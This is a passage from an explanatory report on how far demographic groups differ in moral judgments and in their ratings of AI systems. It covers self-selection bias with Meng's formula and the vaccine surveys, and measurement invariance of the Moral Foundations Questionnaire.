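Women and Black respondents rated most values as slightly more important than other groups did. On what appears to be a scale from 0 to 1, women rated fairness 0.05 higher than men did (about 0.2 standard deviations), and Black respondents rated it 0.08 higher than white respondents did (about 0.3 standard deviations). The setting mattered more, since respondents rated fairness 0.18 lower for film recommendations than for bank loans. All the traits, the setting and the sample together explained only 7 to 15% of the variance in these ratings.

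Practitioners rated accountability 0.10 lower and privacy 0.08 lower than the representative sample did, about twice the gaps between men and women. They also chose fairness, dignity and inclusiveness more often among their top five, and safety and performance less often. Jakesch and colleagues estimate that the low numbers of women and Black people among the practitioners explain about 15% of their lower importance ratings. Political leaning explains about 27% of their different view of fairness, since 52% of practitioners leaned liberal, compared with 26% of the representative sample.

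The public was almost evenly divided on whether a system's fairness should come before its performance. Liberal-leaning respondents were 15.5% more likely than conservatives to choose fairness (Jakesch and colleagues don't make clear whether they mean percentage points). People who reported experiences of discrimination were no more likely than others to choose it. All three samples preferred privacy to performance and safety to autonomy, so the majority view on those two choices did not depend on which sample was asked.

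Crowdworkers' priorities were largely similar to the public's, which is reassuring for companies that rely on crowdworkers. The fairness question may be an exception. Jakesch and colleagues write that crowdworkers were less likely than the representative sample to put performance first, but their regression coefficient has the opposite sign.

### Algorithms that favour disadvantaged groups

Most people support fairness in the abstract, so a survey that asks only whether fairness matters is likely to find agreement. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) asked a more specific question in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*. They recruited 1,193 Americans through Prolific. About half read about an algorithm that recommends job applicants for interview, and the other half read about one that recommends defendants for release on bail.

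Each participant read about one randomly assigned version of the algorithm. A "fair" version treated similar people equally whatever their demographic group. An "affirmative" version favoured members of groups that have historically suffered discrimination, while a "discriminatory" version favoured historically privileged groups. In a control version, participants learned nothing about whom the algorithm favoured. The descriptions avoided the words "affirmative" and "discriminatory" and named no particular groups. Participants then rated how fair and objective the algorithm was, and how much they trusted and supported it.

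Liberals and conservatives gave the fair hiring algorithm similar ratings. Liberals rated the affirmative algorithm about as highly as the fair one, while conservatives rated it about as poorly as the discriminatory one. The link with politics was statistically significant for trust and support, but not for perceived fairness. In the bail experiment, participants divided by race instead. Non-White participants rated the affirmative algorithm higher than White participants did on all four measures, but the two groups did not detectably differ on the other versions. Gender made no significant difference in either experiment.

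The usual effect sizes make these divisions look minor. Lima and colleagues report partial eta squared, which is similar to variance explained but leaves out the variation that other factors account for. It was 0.02 to 0.03 both for the interaction between politics and type of hiring algorithm and for the interaction between race and type of bail algorithm. One reason is that the groups agreed about some versions, which lowers the overall effect size even though they disagreed about the affirmative one. That disagreement still matters to anyone deciding whether to build an affirmative algorithm, because liberals and conservatives would give different advice.

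The researchers would have found political agreement if they had asked only about the fair version, and a split if they had asked only about the affirmative version. They also asked participants which groups have historically been marginalised. Liberals named racial minorities more often than conservatives did, and in the bail experiment White participants named them less often than other participants did. Some of the moral disagreement may therefore be a disagreement about facts. But telling some participants that hiring or bail decisions had been systematically unjust had no detectable effect on their ratings.

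The bail result for politics is much less certain than the hiring result. In the bail experiment, liberals also seemed to like the affirmative algorithm more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only about 150 people read each version in each experiment.

### Ratings of chatbots and harmful text

Developers also collect judgments about whether a chatbot's answers are good or safe, and use them to train and test their systems. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) treats safety as a matter on which people can reasonably disagree. Its more detailed set of ratings covers 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. The researchers recruited 123 American raters, balanced across age and ethnic groups, and dropped 19 for careless work. Each of the remaining 104 rated every conversation for harmful content, unfair bias,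 misinformation, political content and policy violations.

About 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". Aroyo and colleagues compare racial groups mainly by how much their members agree with each other, and which group agrees most depends on the measure. Latine raters agreed most on a measure that corrects for chance agreement, while White raters agreed most when measured by the share who chose the most popular answer. Both can be true if White raters gave the same answer to most conversations, because correcting for chance discounts that kind of agreement.

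The difference between experts and ordinary raters is easier to interpret. In 30% of the conversations, a safety expert chose "unsafe" while the majority of raters chose "safe", and the reverse happened in only 4%. The share labelled unsafe was therefore 26 percentage points higher for experts than for the majority. Majority voting exaggerates this gap, because a conversation that 45% of raters consider unsafe still counts as safe. Even so, a company that switched between experts and the public would get substantially different safety labels.

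Ratings of hateful or abusive text also vary with the rater's identity. Aroyo and colleagues cite work by Goyal and others, who found statistically significant differences in toxicity ratings between African American and LGBTQ raters and raters in neither group. Abusive text often targets these groups, so their ratings may reflect knowledge that other raters lack.

Kirk and colleagues collected conversations that can be used to test whether people from different backgrounds prefer different chatbots. Participants chose their own topics, and their backgrounds had some influence on what they chose. Women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, and Americans brought up abortion more than people from any other region. Overall, 11% of the identity coefficients were significant, compared with the 1% expected by chance alone.

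The researchers also ranked 21 language models by people's ratings. Mistral-7B placed seven positions higher among participants from Africa than overall, and Llama-7B placed seven lower in Asia. Some of this is probably noise, because the order of the top ten models was unstable even among random samples of 100 people. Regional differences could also reflect both what people talked about and what they valued.

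Kirk and colleagues also simulated having a small panel choose one model for everyone. They repeatedly drew panels from their US sample, let each panel pick its favourite model, and checked how well that model suited the wider group. All-male panels tended to choose models that suited other people less well. Panels of 100 White participants did better for the population as a whole than representative panels of the same size, but worse for people who weren't White, a loss that an average over the whole population would have hidden.

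No model came close to pleasing everyone. When participants saw the most popular model beside three others chosen at random, they picked it only 45% of the time. People who asked essentially the same question also rated the answers differently. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists.

*Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues, 2026) reports a "demographic sensitivity" of only 0.12 when three language models rated the safety of prompts accompanied by descriptions of people's demographic backgrounds. No people rated the prompts for this test, so the low figure doesn't show that human groups agree about safety.

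### Where the pattern holds and where it fails

Differences by gender and education were the most consistently weak. Both had small or undetectable effects across the 145 moral scenarios and in the bail survey, and gender made no detectable difference to views of affirmative algorithms. There are exceptions, such as the 12-point gender gap over Ned, but someone who knew only a respondent's gender or education could rarely predict their answer much better than by guessing.

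The effect of politics is far less consistent across studies. It was small in the Moral Machine and the 145 scenarios, but liberals and conservatives differed by about a standard deviation in their views on bail algorithms. The most likely reason is that people already have political views about crime and discrimination but not about trolley problems. If so, weak political differences over trolley problems are a poor guide to how people would want an AI system to handle contested subjects.

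Race mattered in some fairness questions but not in others, and the effect of age sometimes reversed from one story to the next. Differences between countries and between professionals and the public were often harder to dismiss.

The table gives the largest clear difference from each study. These figures probably overstate typical differences, because chance tends to inflate the largest of many results. They are also in different units, so comparing their sizes doesn't show which divide is deepest.

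| Study | Recruitment | Question type | Largest group difference | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hauser and colleagues | Volunteers on a website | Is the act permissible, yes or no? | 15, between under-20s and people in their fifties, on Frank's act (groups of at least 100 people) | Percentage points |
| Awad and colleagues, trolley problems | Volunteers on a website, 42 countries | Forced choice | 0.67, between a country's relational mobility and its support for sacrifice in Switch | Correlation across countries |
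| Grgić-Hlača and colleagues | Paid US participants | Fairness rating from 1 to 7 | 1.6, between very liberal and very conservative respondents, on juvenile misdemeanours | Scale points |
| Jakesch and colleagues | US sample matched to the census, crowdworkers, AI practitioners | Importance ratings and choices between values | 15.5, between liberals and conservatives, on putting fairness before performance | Per cent "more likely" |
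| Lima and colleagues | Paid US participants | Ratings of one randomly assigned algorithm | 0.03, for politics in hiring and race in bail | Partial eta squared |
| Aroyo and colleagues | Recruited US raters and in-house experts | Is the conversation safe? | 26, between experts and the majority of raters | Percentage points |
| Kirk and colleagues | Paid participants, 75 countries | Ratings of chatbot replies from 1 to 100 | 7, between one region and the whole sample | Places in a ranking of 21 models |

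## Can self-selection hide group differences?

Almost everyone in these studies volunteered, some for pay and some out of curiosity. Self-selection, where people decide for themselves whether to take part, can hide a difference between groups, exaggerate one, or create one that doesn't exist. The effect depends on whether people with certain opinions are more likely to take part, and whether this tendency is stronger in one group than in another. Even if a sample has too many men, the measured gap between men and women will be about right as long as the men and women who take part answer like the men and women who don't.

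### How people reach the Moral Machine, and where they leave

The Moral Machine's comparison of groups included only people who heard about the website, visited it, finished a session of 13 dilemmas and agreed to answer questions about themselves.

The website spread virally. Players could share a summary of their decisions with their social network, so many newcomers probably heard about it from people like themselves. Until November 2016 visitors had to read English, and the team added nine other languages gradually, up to March 2017. People who heard about the website were presumably more likely to visit if they were interested in self-driving cars. Awad and colleagues describe their sample as close to the "internet-connected, tech-savvy population" that follows this technology.

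Some visitors left partway through. According to Rahwan's *Reporting Summary* (2018), a methods form that accompanies the article, players completed 2.86 million sessions. Those sessions would contain about 37.2 million of the 39.6 million decisions in the data, so roughly 2.4 million came from sessions that people abandoned. If people left halfway through on average, they abandoned about one session in nine. The team didn't collect their reasons for leaving. Someone who thinks that nobody should rank lives by age or fitness has a good reason to quit, and if many such people do, the remaining players will look more alike than the public does.

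The largest measurable loss of participants came at the last step. Of 2.3 million users, about 586,000, or a quarter, gave demographic information. The comparison of groups uses 492,921 of them, perhaps because it requires answers to all six questions. Part of the loss is harmless because the team added the survey four months after the launch, so the earliest players never saw it. Of those who gave their details, 27% were women. Most had been to college and were in their 20s or 30s.

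Players were offered the survey after the dilemmas. Some had already seen a summary of their decisions, and a player who had just learned that they tended to sacrifice large people might be less willing to take the survey. The software chose at random who saw the summary first, so researchers could use the data to check whether seeing it changed who answered.

### How selection changes a gap

Suppose that 70% of group A and 50% of group B favour an option, a gap of 20 points. If supporters in group B are twice as likely as opponents to take part, while opinion has no effect on participation in group A, supporters will make up 67% of B's participants and the gap will shrink to about 3 points. If this happens in group A instead of group B, supporters will make up 82% of A's participants and the gap will grow to 32 points.

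More generally, if a share *p* of a group supports the option and supporters are *r* times as likely as opponents to take part, the share of supporters among the participants is

$$p' = \frac{rp}{rp + (1 - p)}$$

| Who is more likely to take part | Group A in the sample | Group B in the sample | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Supporters in B, twice as likely | 70% | 66.7% | 3.3 points |
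| Supporters in B, three times as likely | 70% | 75% | −5 points |
| Supporters in A, twice as likely | 82.4% | 50% | 32.4 points |
| Supporters in both groups, twice as likely | 82.4% | 66.7% | 15.7 points |

In the third row, selection reverses the difference, so B seems to favour the option more than A does. In the last row, selection is equally strong in both groups, and the gap narrows only slightly because A starts closer to the maximum.

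The formula also gives the amount of selection needed to hide a gap. Selection multiplies a group's odds (its number of supporters per opponent) by *r*. The odds are 70/30 in group A and 50/50 in group B, so selection in B alone hides the gap completely when *r* is about 2.3. Much weaker selection can distort a small gap. If women in the Moral Machine spared the female characters in about 61.5% of gender dilemmas and men in 55.5%, which fits the six-point gap estimated earlier, the women's odds are only 1.28 times the men's. Selection among women alone could have created the whole gap by multiplying their odds by 1.28, or halved a true gap of about 12 points by dividing their odds by the same amount.

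Self-selection can hide a group difference even if nobody's opinion about sparing women affects their decision to take part. Imagine that technology enthusiasts make up 20% of both groups, and that 70% of them favour sparing women whichever group they belong to. Among everyone else, 70% of group A and 45% of group B favour it. The population figures are then 70% and 50%, as before. If 90% of the participants from each group are enthusiasts, the survey figures are 70% for group A and 67.5% for group B, so the gap almost disappears. This seems the most likely way for a viral website about self-driving cars to make groups look similar. It requires that enthusiasts from different groups agree more than other people do, which nobody can check with data from enthusiasts alone.

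### Why a huge sample doesn't help

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error of a self-selected average. Let *G* be a person's answer, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Let *R* be 1 if the data include that person's answer and 0 if they don't. Out of a population of *N* people, *n* answer, so the share who answer is *f* = *n*/*N*. The sample average is the population average of *R* × *G* divided by *f*. Subtracting the true average of *G* leaves the covariance of *R* and *G* divided by *f*, and rewriting the covariance as a correlation gives

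$$\bar{G}_n - \bar{G}_N = \rho_{R,G} \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma_G$$

The left side is the error, the sample average minus the population average. On the right, ρ is the correlation between whether people answer and what their answer is, which Meng calls the data defect correlation. It is positive if supporters are more likely to take part. The middle term depends on the share of the population that answers, and it falls to zero when everyone does. The last term, σ, is the standard deviation of answers in the population, which would be zero if everyone agreed, since one respondent would then be enough to give the population average.

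The formula assumes that people answer truthfully, but it assumes nothing about how they came to take part. Even a tiny correlation can produce a large error. In the example above, suppose one person in a thousand from group B takes part, and supporters are twice as likely to do so as opponents. The correlation is then only about 0.01, but the middle term is about 32 and σ is 0.5, so the error is nearly 17 percentage points, which matches the rise from 50% to 67%.

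A random sample avoids this because chance keeps the correlation close to zero, and the larger the population, the closer it stays. Nothing comparable restrains it when people select themselves. From a large survey on the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and having an answer in the data. With 2.3 million responses, 1% of eligible voters, that would produce an error of

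$$0.005 \times \sqrt{99} \times 0.5 \approx 0.025$$

or 2.5 percentage points. A simple random sample of 400 people has a typical error of the same size.

The Moral Machine also had 2.3 million users, but nobody can calculate the correlation for its dilemmas because that requires knowing the true population average. No official record exists of how a whole country would answer a trolley problem.

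### A test with a known answer

Vaccination is one of the few subjects on which researchers can compare surveys with official counts. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) examined three online surveys that asked Americans whether they had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. One recruited about 250,000 people a week through Facebook. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey had about 75,000 respondents in each two-week round. The third, by Axios and Ipsos, had about 1,000 per round, but Ipsos had recruited its panel from a random sample of postal addresses and gave tablets and internet access to members who had none at home.

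By May 2021 the Facebook survey was overestimating vaccination by 17 percentage points and the Census Bureau's survey by 14. The Axios–Ipsos survey was about 4 points too high. In April, the Facebook survey's estimate was no more accurate than one from a random sample of fewer than ten people. Its margin of error was nevertheless minute, because the usual formula considers only the number of respondents and ignores how they came to respond. (The calculation counts false answers as well as selection, so some of the error may come from people who misreported their vaccination.)

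The Facebook survey was designed mainly for comparisons between places, times and groups, so an error in the national level might seem beside the point. The same applies to moral surveys when the question is how far groups differ. Applying Meng's formula to two groups and subtracting gives the error in the gap:

$$\text{error in gap} = \rho_A\sqrt{\frac{1-f_A}{f_A}}\,\sigma_A - \rho_B\sqrt{\frac{1-f_B}{f_B}}\,\sigma_B$$

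If selection pushes both groups' averages up by the same amount, the errors cancel and the gap is correct, however wrong both averages are.

*Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) tests how well the errors in two groups' estimates cancel when the groups are compared. It compares the gap between men's and women's vaccination rates in the US Facebook survey with the official gap from February to May 2021. Both sources showed that women were more likely to be vaccinated, but the survey understated the difference. The survey's median error was 18 percentage points for the overall vaccination rate and 3 points for the gender gap. Its estimate of the gap was as accurate as one from a random sample of about 2,000 people, while its estimate of the overall rate was only as accurate as one from a random sample of 7.

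This is reassuring for large gaps but much less so for small ones. An error of 3 points would matter little if two groups were 30 points apart, but it would reduce a true gap of 6 points to 3. The large self-selected survey did hide part of a group difference here, though it is uncertain how far this carries over to moral questions. People who care about their health may be especially willing to answer a health survey, and that link is probably stronger than any link between playing the Moral Machine and preferring to spare women.

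Comparisons between other groups were less accurate. Bradley and colleagues ranked the US states by vaccination rate in March 2021 and found that the Facebook survey's ranking agreed little with the official one (rank correlation 0.31). By May the correlation had risen to 0.78. Perhaps the states' vaccination rates were so close together in March that modest errors scrambled their order.

### What reweighting can and cannot repair

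The usual remedy for an unrepresentative sample is post-stratification, which reweights the sample so that its demographics match the population's. Awad and colleagues tried this for the Moral Machine's American respondents, using about 15 million records from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey.

They first divided people into cells by age (six levels), gender (two), income (five) and education (five), which makes 300 possible combinations. The Moral Machine had no American respondents in 20 of these cells, so the researchers dropped them. The dropped cells contained less than 4% of the people in the census data. For each remaining cell, the researchers divided its share of the census data by its share of the Moral Machine sample. The result is the weight for everyone in that cell. If young men with a certain income and education make up 4% of the players but 1% of the population,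 each of their decisions counts as a quarter of a decision. A group with 0.2% of the players and 1% of the population gets a weight of 5. The researchers used these weights to recalculate the nine overall preferences, but they did not recalculate the gaps between groups.

The preferences changed little. The main exception was the preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers, the second weakest of the nine. The other eight kept the same direction and order, and the strongest moved only slightly.

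This is good evidence that the sample's excess of young men had little effect on the overall preferences, at least in the United States, but it is poor evidence about group differences. Reweighting can shift an overall average only if the groups in the sample already differ. Suppose women and men in the sample are 6 points apart. Doubling women's share of the sample from a quarter to a half would then move the overall average by only 1.5 points, even if selection had hidden a much larger gap in the population. The small change therefore follows from the small differences within the sample and can't independently confirm them.

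Weighting can't correct for selection within a cell. In group B, for example, supporters were twice as likely as opponents to take part, so 99 participants would include 66 supporters and 33 opponents. If the whole group falls into one cell and gets a weight of 3, they count as 198 supporters and 99 opponents, and the share of supporters is still 67%. Finer cells help only if they separate the people who take part from those who don't. The method assumes that participants in a cell resemble non-participants in the same cell, which Awad and colleagues call "a strong assumption". Their cells leave out politics and religion, which the census data don't cover, as well as interest in technology, which may matter most.

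The vaccine surveys show that this assumption can fail badly. The Facebook survey did not weight by education, and its weighted sample underrepresented people without a college degree by nearly 20 points, which explains part of its error. But the Census Bureau's survey did weight by education and race, and still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points in late May. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one round of the Axios–Ipsos survey using only age and gender, two of the main variables in the Facebook survey's weights. This raised its overestimate by about one point, to 2 points, when the Facebook survey's was 11. Most of the difference in accuracy therefore came from how the surveys had recruited people.

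### How well does the Moral Machine's defence hold up?

Awad and colleagues discuss the weaknesses of their sample and warn policymakers against treating the results as conclusive evidence of what societies prefer. They also give several reasons to trust the data.

Among players who took the demographic survey, all nine preferences pointed the same way as among the full set of players and were similar in size. So although three quarters of users dropped out at this last step, their loss probably didn't change the overall results much. But the comparison can't detect selection at earlier steps, because everyone in it had already found the website and chosen to play. It also can't show whether the gap between, say, religious and non-religious players is the same among people who skipped the survey, because nobody knows which of them are religious.

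They also argue that the players may be the right population to study, since people who follow self-driving cars are the most likely to have opinions about them and to buy them early. That argument is reasonable for a manufacturer that wants to know its first customers, but weaker for public rules, because a self-driving car can also hit people who have never thought about the technology. Accepting it also means dropping the broader claim, because if the sample represents only enthusiasts, it shows only that group differences are weak among enthusiasts.

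The most interesting evidence is that the Moral Machine results match known cultural patterns. The three clusters of countries broadly follow the Inglehart–Welzel map, which groups countries by how their residents answer surveys about values. Across 72 countries, those culturally further from the United States, as measured by the World Values Survey, also tended to differ more from it in their Moral Machine preferences, with a rank correlation of 0.49. The data clearly contain information about moral preferences, because neither random clicking nor self-selection strong enough to hide every cultural difference would have produced this pattern.

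But the match is about countries, while the claim about weak demographic differences is about groups of people. Suppose the website attracted young, educated technology enthusiasts everywhere. Swedish enthusiasts might still differ from Indonesian ones in the expected way, so the map of countries would look right. Within each country, the older or less educated participants might be unusually similar to the young enthusiasts, and the map would not show this.

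A correct map can still understate the differences between countries. Yang and colleagues report that in India, 74% of the Facebook survey's weighted respondents had been to college, compared with 13% of adults in the census, and 75% lived in cities, compared with 31%. If the Moral Machine's Indian players were similarly unusual, and if educated city-dwellers in different countries are more alike than the rest of their populations are, the website will have understated how far India is from the West, and a rank correlation wouldn't detect this.

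### The same questions in two kinds of sample

A more direct test is to ask an opt-in sample and a random sample the same moral question and compare the group differences. Members of an opt-in sample sign up themselves, through advertisements or social media. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) comes close to this test. It took five questions from an opt-in poll of 1,500 American adults by The Economist/YouGov (2023) and asked them, with the same wording, in a survey of 5,140 adults recruited by post from randomly chosen addresses.

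In the opt-in poll, 48% of adults under 30 thought that abortion should always be illegal or be legal only in special circumstances, compared with 23% in the random sample. The opt-in poll had only 208 respondents under 30, but sampling error would typically account for only 3 or 4 points of the 25-point difference. Age differences on abortion are normally substantial. In an earlier Pew Research Center survey, 26% of adults under 30 thought that abortion should be illegal in all or most cases, compared with 39% of older adults. If the figure for older adults in the opt-in poll was near 39%, that poll reversed the age gap.

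The poll also reported that 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. In the random sample, the figure was 3% in every age group. Anyone who relied on the opt-in poll would have inferred an age difference that didn't appear in the better survey.

However, Pew Research Center suspects the cause is people who answer carelessly to earn a reward, many of whom falsely claim to be under 30, so selection by opinion is probably not to blame. The Moral Machine paid nobody, so it should have less of this problem than a paid panel. In both cases, though, the errors are uneven. When Pew Research Center surveyed three opt-in and three randomly recruited panels of about 5,000 people each in 2021, it found errors concentrated in certain subgroups, even after weighting each sample on 12 variables. Such errors do not cancel when researchers subtract one group's average from another's, so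 the comparison between groups can be badly wrong even when the overall average is nearly right.

The Moral Machine can be compared with surveys that recruited people in other ways. If men and women gave similar answers in the Moral Machine mainly because it attracted technology enthusiasts, the gap between them should be wider in these other surveys, but it mostly isn't. Gender differences were also small among the paid participants in the bail study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues and in the sample that Jakesch and colleagues matched to the US census. The questions differed between surveys, and the samples probably also missed people who never answer surveys online. Still, selection is unlikely to have hidden a large gender gap in all of them, so it is probably not the main reason that gender differences look weak. The case is less clear for politics, where differences were larger in the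 paid samples than in the Moral Machine. The questions put to the paid samples were also more political, and separating the effect of the topic from the effect of who took part would require asking both kinds of sample the same questions.

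## Do the questions measure the same thing in every group?

Even a perfect random sample can give a misleading comparison if the same answer means different things in two groups. Suppose a survey asks people to rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly they believe that children should obey their parents. Two people with equally strong beliefs may choose different ratings, one a 4 and the other a 3, because the second person lives among people who are stricter. Measurement invariance is the condition that people with the same underlying view give the same answers, on average, whatever their group. When it fails, two groups can disagree and still produce nearly identical averages.

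### How a question can hide a difference

Psychologists usually describe an answer to a rating question with a simple model:

$$\text{answer} = \text{intercept} + \text{loading} \times \text{underlying view} + \text{error}$$

The underlying view is what researchers want to measure, such as how much a person values loyalty. They can't observe it directly, so they infer it from answers to several related questions. The intercept is the expected answer when the underlying view is zero, an arbitrary reference point. The loading is how much the expected answer rises when the underlying view rises by one unit. Error covers everything else, such as slips and moods, and averages out in a large group.

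Take two groups whose average views on loyalty are 0.5 apart, with group A at 0.5 and group B at 0. The loading is 1 in both. The intercept is 3.0 in group B but only 2.6 in group A, perhaps because a translator chose a stronger word in A's language and people hesitate to agree with it. The average answers are then

$$A:\ 2.6 + 1 \times 0.5 = 3.1 \qquad\qquad B:\ 3.0 + 1 \times 0 = 3.0$$

The survey shows a gap of 0.1, a fifth of the real one. The same intercepts can also produce a gap where none exists. If both groups had an average view of 0, A's answers would average 2.6 and B's 3.0, so B would seem to value loyalty more. If A's intercept were 0.4 higher than B's instead of lower, the real gap of 0.5 would appear as 0.9.

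Unequal loadings also distort comparisons. If a question has a loading of 1 in one group and 0.2 in another, an equally strong view raises the answer five times as much in the first group as in the second.

### Three levels of invariance

Researchers distinguish three levels, each stricter than the one before.

| Level | What is the same in every group | What researchers may compare |
|---|---|---|
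| Configural | Which questions belong to which underlying view | Only the general structure of the answers |
| Metric | The structure and the loadings | Relationships, such as how closely purity goes with conservatism |
| Scalar | The structure, the loadings and the intercepts | Group averages |

*Cross-Cultural Analysis of Volition*, for example, compared how a personality trait relates to well-being in Germany, New Zealand and Bangladesh, so metric invariance was enough. Comparing two groups' average moral judgments requires scalar invariance.

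To test the levels, researchers first fit the model to all groups at once, requiring only the same structure. They then force the loadings to be equal across groups, and then the intercepts as well, checking each time how much worse the model fits. *Stigma of Mental Illness in Germans and Turkish Immigrants in Germany* used this procedure before comparing its two groups. A common measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI), which is 1 for a perfect fit. By a widely used rule, if the CFI drops by more than 0.01 after a constraint is added, the groups don't meet that constraint.

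The procedure compares questions with one another, so it can only detect a distortion that affects some questions more than others. The table shows the observed gaps on three loyalty questions when the real gap is 0.5 and every loading is 1.

| Group A's intercepts | Gap on question 1 | Gap on question 2 | Gap on question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as group B's | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 lower on question 1 only | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
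| 0.4 lower on all three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If only question 1 is distorted, researchers can spot it and either drop it or give it a separate intercept in each group. But the questionnaire still passes the test if all three questions are distorted equally, because the answers look exactly like those of two groups whose views really differ by 0.1.

### Tests of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire

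Most of the evidence on moral questionnaires is about the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which Graham and colleagues published in 2011. It rests on the theory that moral judgment draws on several distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The full version has six questions on each concern, and the short form has four.

The original questionnaire has done badly in comparisons between countries. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), by Atari, Haidt and colleagues, cites researchers who gave the short form to about 8,000 people at universities and colleges in 27 countries and concluded that it didn't support meaningful comparisons between them. In each of the first nine countries tested, the five-concern model produced an impossible correlation, above 1, between two of the concerns. The researchers then regrouped the questions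 and tried nine more countries, where the new model ran in six. Its comparative fit index, on which 1 is the best score, was 0.87 when only the grouping of questions had to match across countries, 0.82 when the loadings also had to be equal, and 0.62 when the intercepts did too.

Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz (2019) were more positive in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, which tested the short form in 30 societies. They found the same five concerns in WEIRD and other cultures, but the loadings differed, so the questionnaire did not reach even the metric level.

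The questionnaire also has problems within the United States. According to PsyPost, nearly nine in ten participants in the study used to create it were White. Davis, Rice and colleagues (2016) gave it to 1,183 Black and White undergraduates in two studies, and both times it reached metric but not scalar invariance. They could therefore compare how scores related to other measures, and they found that conservatism was less closely linked to authority and purity among Black students than among White students. But they had no sound basis for comparing the two groups' average scores, so similar averages on this questionnaire would be weak evidence that Black and White Americans hold similar views.

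Religion provides an example of the opposite error, where a question makes groups look further apart than they are. Crone and Laham (2023), in *Clarifying Measurement Issues With the Purity Subscale of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire*, compared Christians with nonreligious people in four samples totalling 8,005 participants. They traced the measurement problems to a single purity question that acted as a proxy for religious identification. One of the original purity questions asks whether God would approve of a person's act, which an atheist can hardly consider relevant, however much they care about purity. If nonreligious people rate one of the six questions three points lower for a reason like this, their average purity score falls by half a point. van Leeuwen, van Lissa and colleagues (2024), in *Morality as Cooperation, Politics as Conflict*, raise a similar worry about loyalty, since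 a question about loyalty to one's country probably appeals to different people than one about a labour union.

Evidence is mixed on whether the Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures the same thing in men and women. De Buck and Pauwels (2023), in *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, gave a Dutch translation of the short form to 1,496 students and found that it lacked even metric invariance by gender. The full version did much better in Sweden, among 2,282 adults who matched the population by age, sex and region. It reached acceptable scalar invariance for most comparisons by sex, age, education, income, politics and religiosity. The clearest exceptions involved people with very low education or income, whose answers didn't fit the expected structure well.

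The Swedish sample shows how large gender gaps are when measurement is reasonably equal. A table of earlier results in *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations* (Zakharin and Bates, 2026) shows that Swedish women scored 0.21 higher than men on care and 0.11 higher on fairness, while the gaps on the other three concerns were 0.06 or less. So at least in Sweden, unequal measurement is probably not why gender differences look weak. The evidence is less certain for education and income, and online surveys rarely reach enough of the least educated people to check.

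### The 2023 revision

Atari and colleagues published a revised questionnaire, the MFQ-2, in 2023. It replaces fairness with equality, the concern that people should end up with similar shares, and proportionality, the concern that rewards should match contributions. They tested it on 3,902 people in 19 nations, with samples stratified by age, gender and politics.

Exactly equal intercepts are almost impossible to get with 19 groups, so Atari and colleagues used a method called alignment. It lets loadings and intercepts vary between groups and searches for a solution in which most are nearly equal and only a few differ a lot. By convention, researchers accept the result if no more than 25% of the loadings and intercepts differ.

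The loadings were almost all equal. With six questions per concern and 19 nations, each concern has 114 intercepts. By the published percentages, 6 of the 114 differed for care, 28 for loyalty and 45 for purity. Purity exceeded the limit, at 39.5%. Loyalty passed at 24.6%, but one more differing intercept would have put it over. Atari and colleagues attribute the purity result mostly to Argentina and Chile, but by their count these two countries account for only ten of the 45 differing intercepts.

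Other researchers can easily overlook the exception for purity. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024), a study of cultural bias in multilingual language models, describes the MFQ-2's measurement invariance as demonstrated, but the invariance is only approximate and holds for only five of the six concerns.

Purity also showed the largest religious differences in Atari and colleagues' study. On a scale from 1 to 5, Muslims averaged 3.94, Christians 3.21 and nonreligious people 2.45. Unequal intercepts are unlikely to explain a gap of this size. The score averages six questions, so an error of one point on one question changes it by only 0.17. To create the whole gap between Muslims and nonreligious people, all six questions would have to be off by about 1.5 points in the same direction. But women scored only 0.09 points higher than men on purity, and an error of about half a point on one question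 could create or hide that difference.

### Different standards of comparison

Invariance tests can't detect a shift that affects every question equally, and such shifts are quite likely. *Remapping the foundations of morality* (2021), which analysed 11,496 people's answers to the original questionnaire, found that a model needed a general factor shared by all the questions to fit well. This factor may partly reflect acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content.

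Heine and colleagues (2002) described another cause, the reference-group effect, in which people rate themselves by comparison with those around them. Experts on East Asia and North America agreed that East Asians are more collectivist, but questionnaires did not show it. When asked how much they value group harmony, Japanese respondents may compare themselves with other Japanese people, and Canadians with other Canadians, so both may choose middling answers. The expected differences grew when Heine and colleagues manipulated which group people compared themselves with. People from different cultural backgrounds living in the same country also differed more than people living in different countries, presumably because those in the same country shared a standard of comparison.

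This suggests that the effect hides differences between countries more than differences between demographic groups within one. It could still matter within a country, since people tend to mix with others like themselves. A churchgoer who compares herself with her congregation may rate her respect for tradition as moderate, while a secular student with the same view may consider himself old-fashioned. Political labels have the same weakness, because someone who is conservative by their friends' standards may be liberal by their country's. Van Leeuwen and colleagues note that people sometimes place themselves inaccurately.

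Atari and colleagues' national averages show how hard it is to separate people's real views from how they use the response scale. Of the 19 nations, Japan had the lowest average on every concern except purity, and Egypt had the highest on every concern except authority. Egyptians may care more about almost every moral concern, or they may be readier to say that a statement describes them "extremely well".

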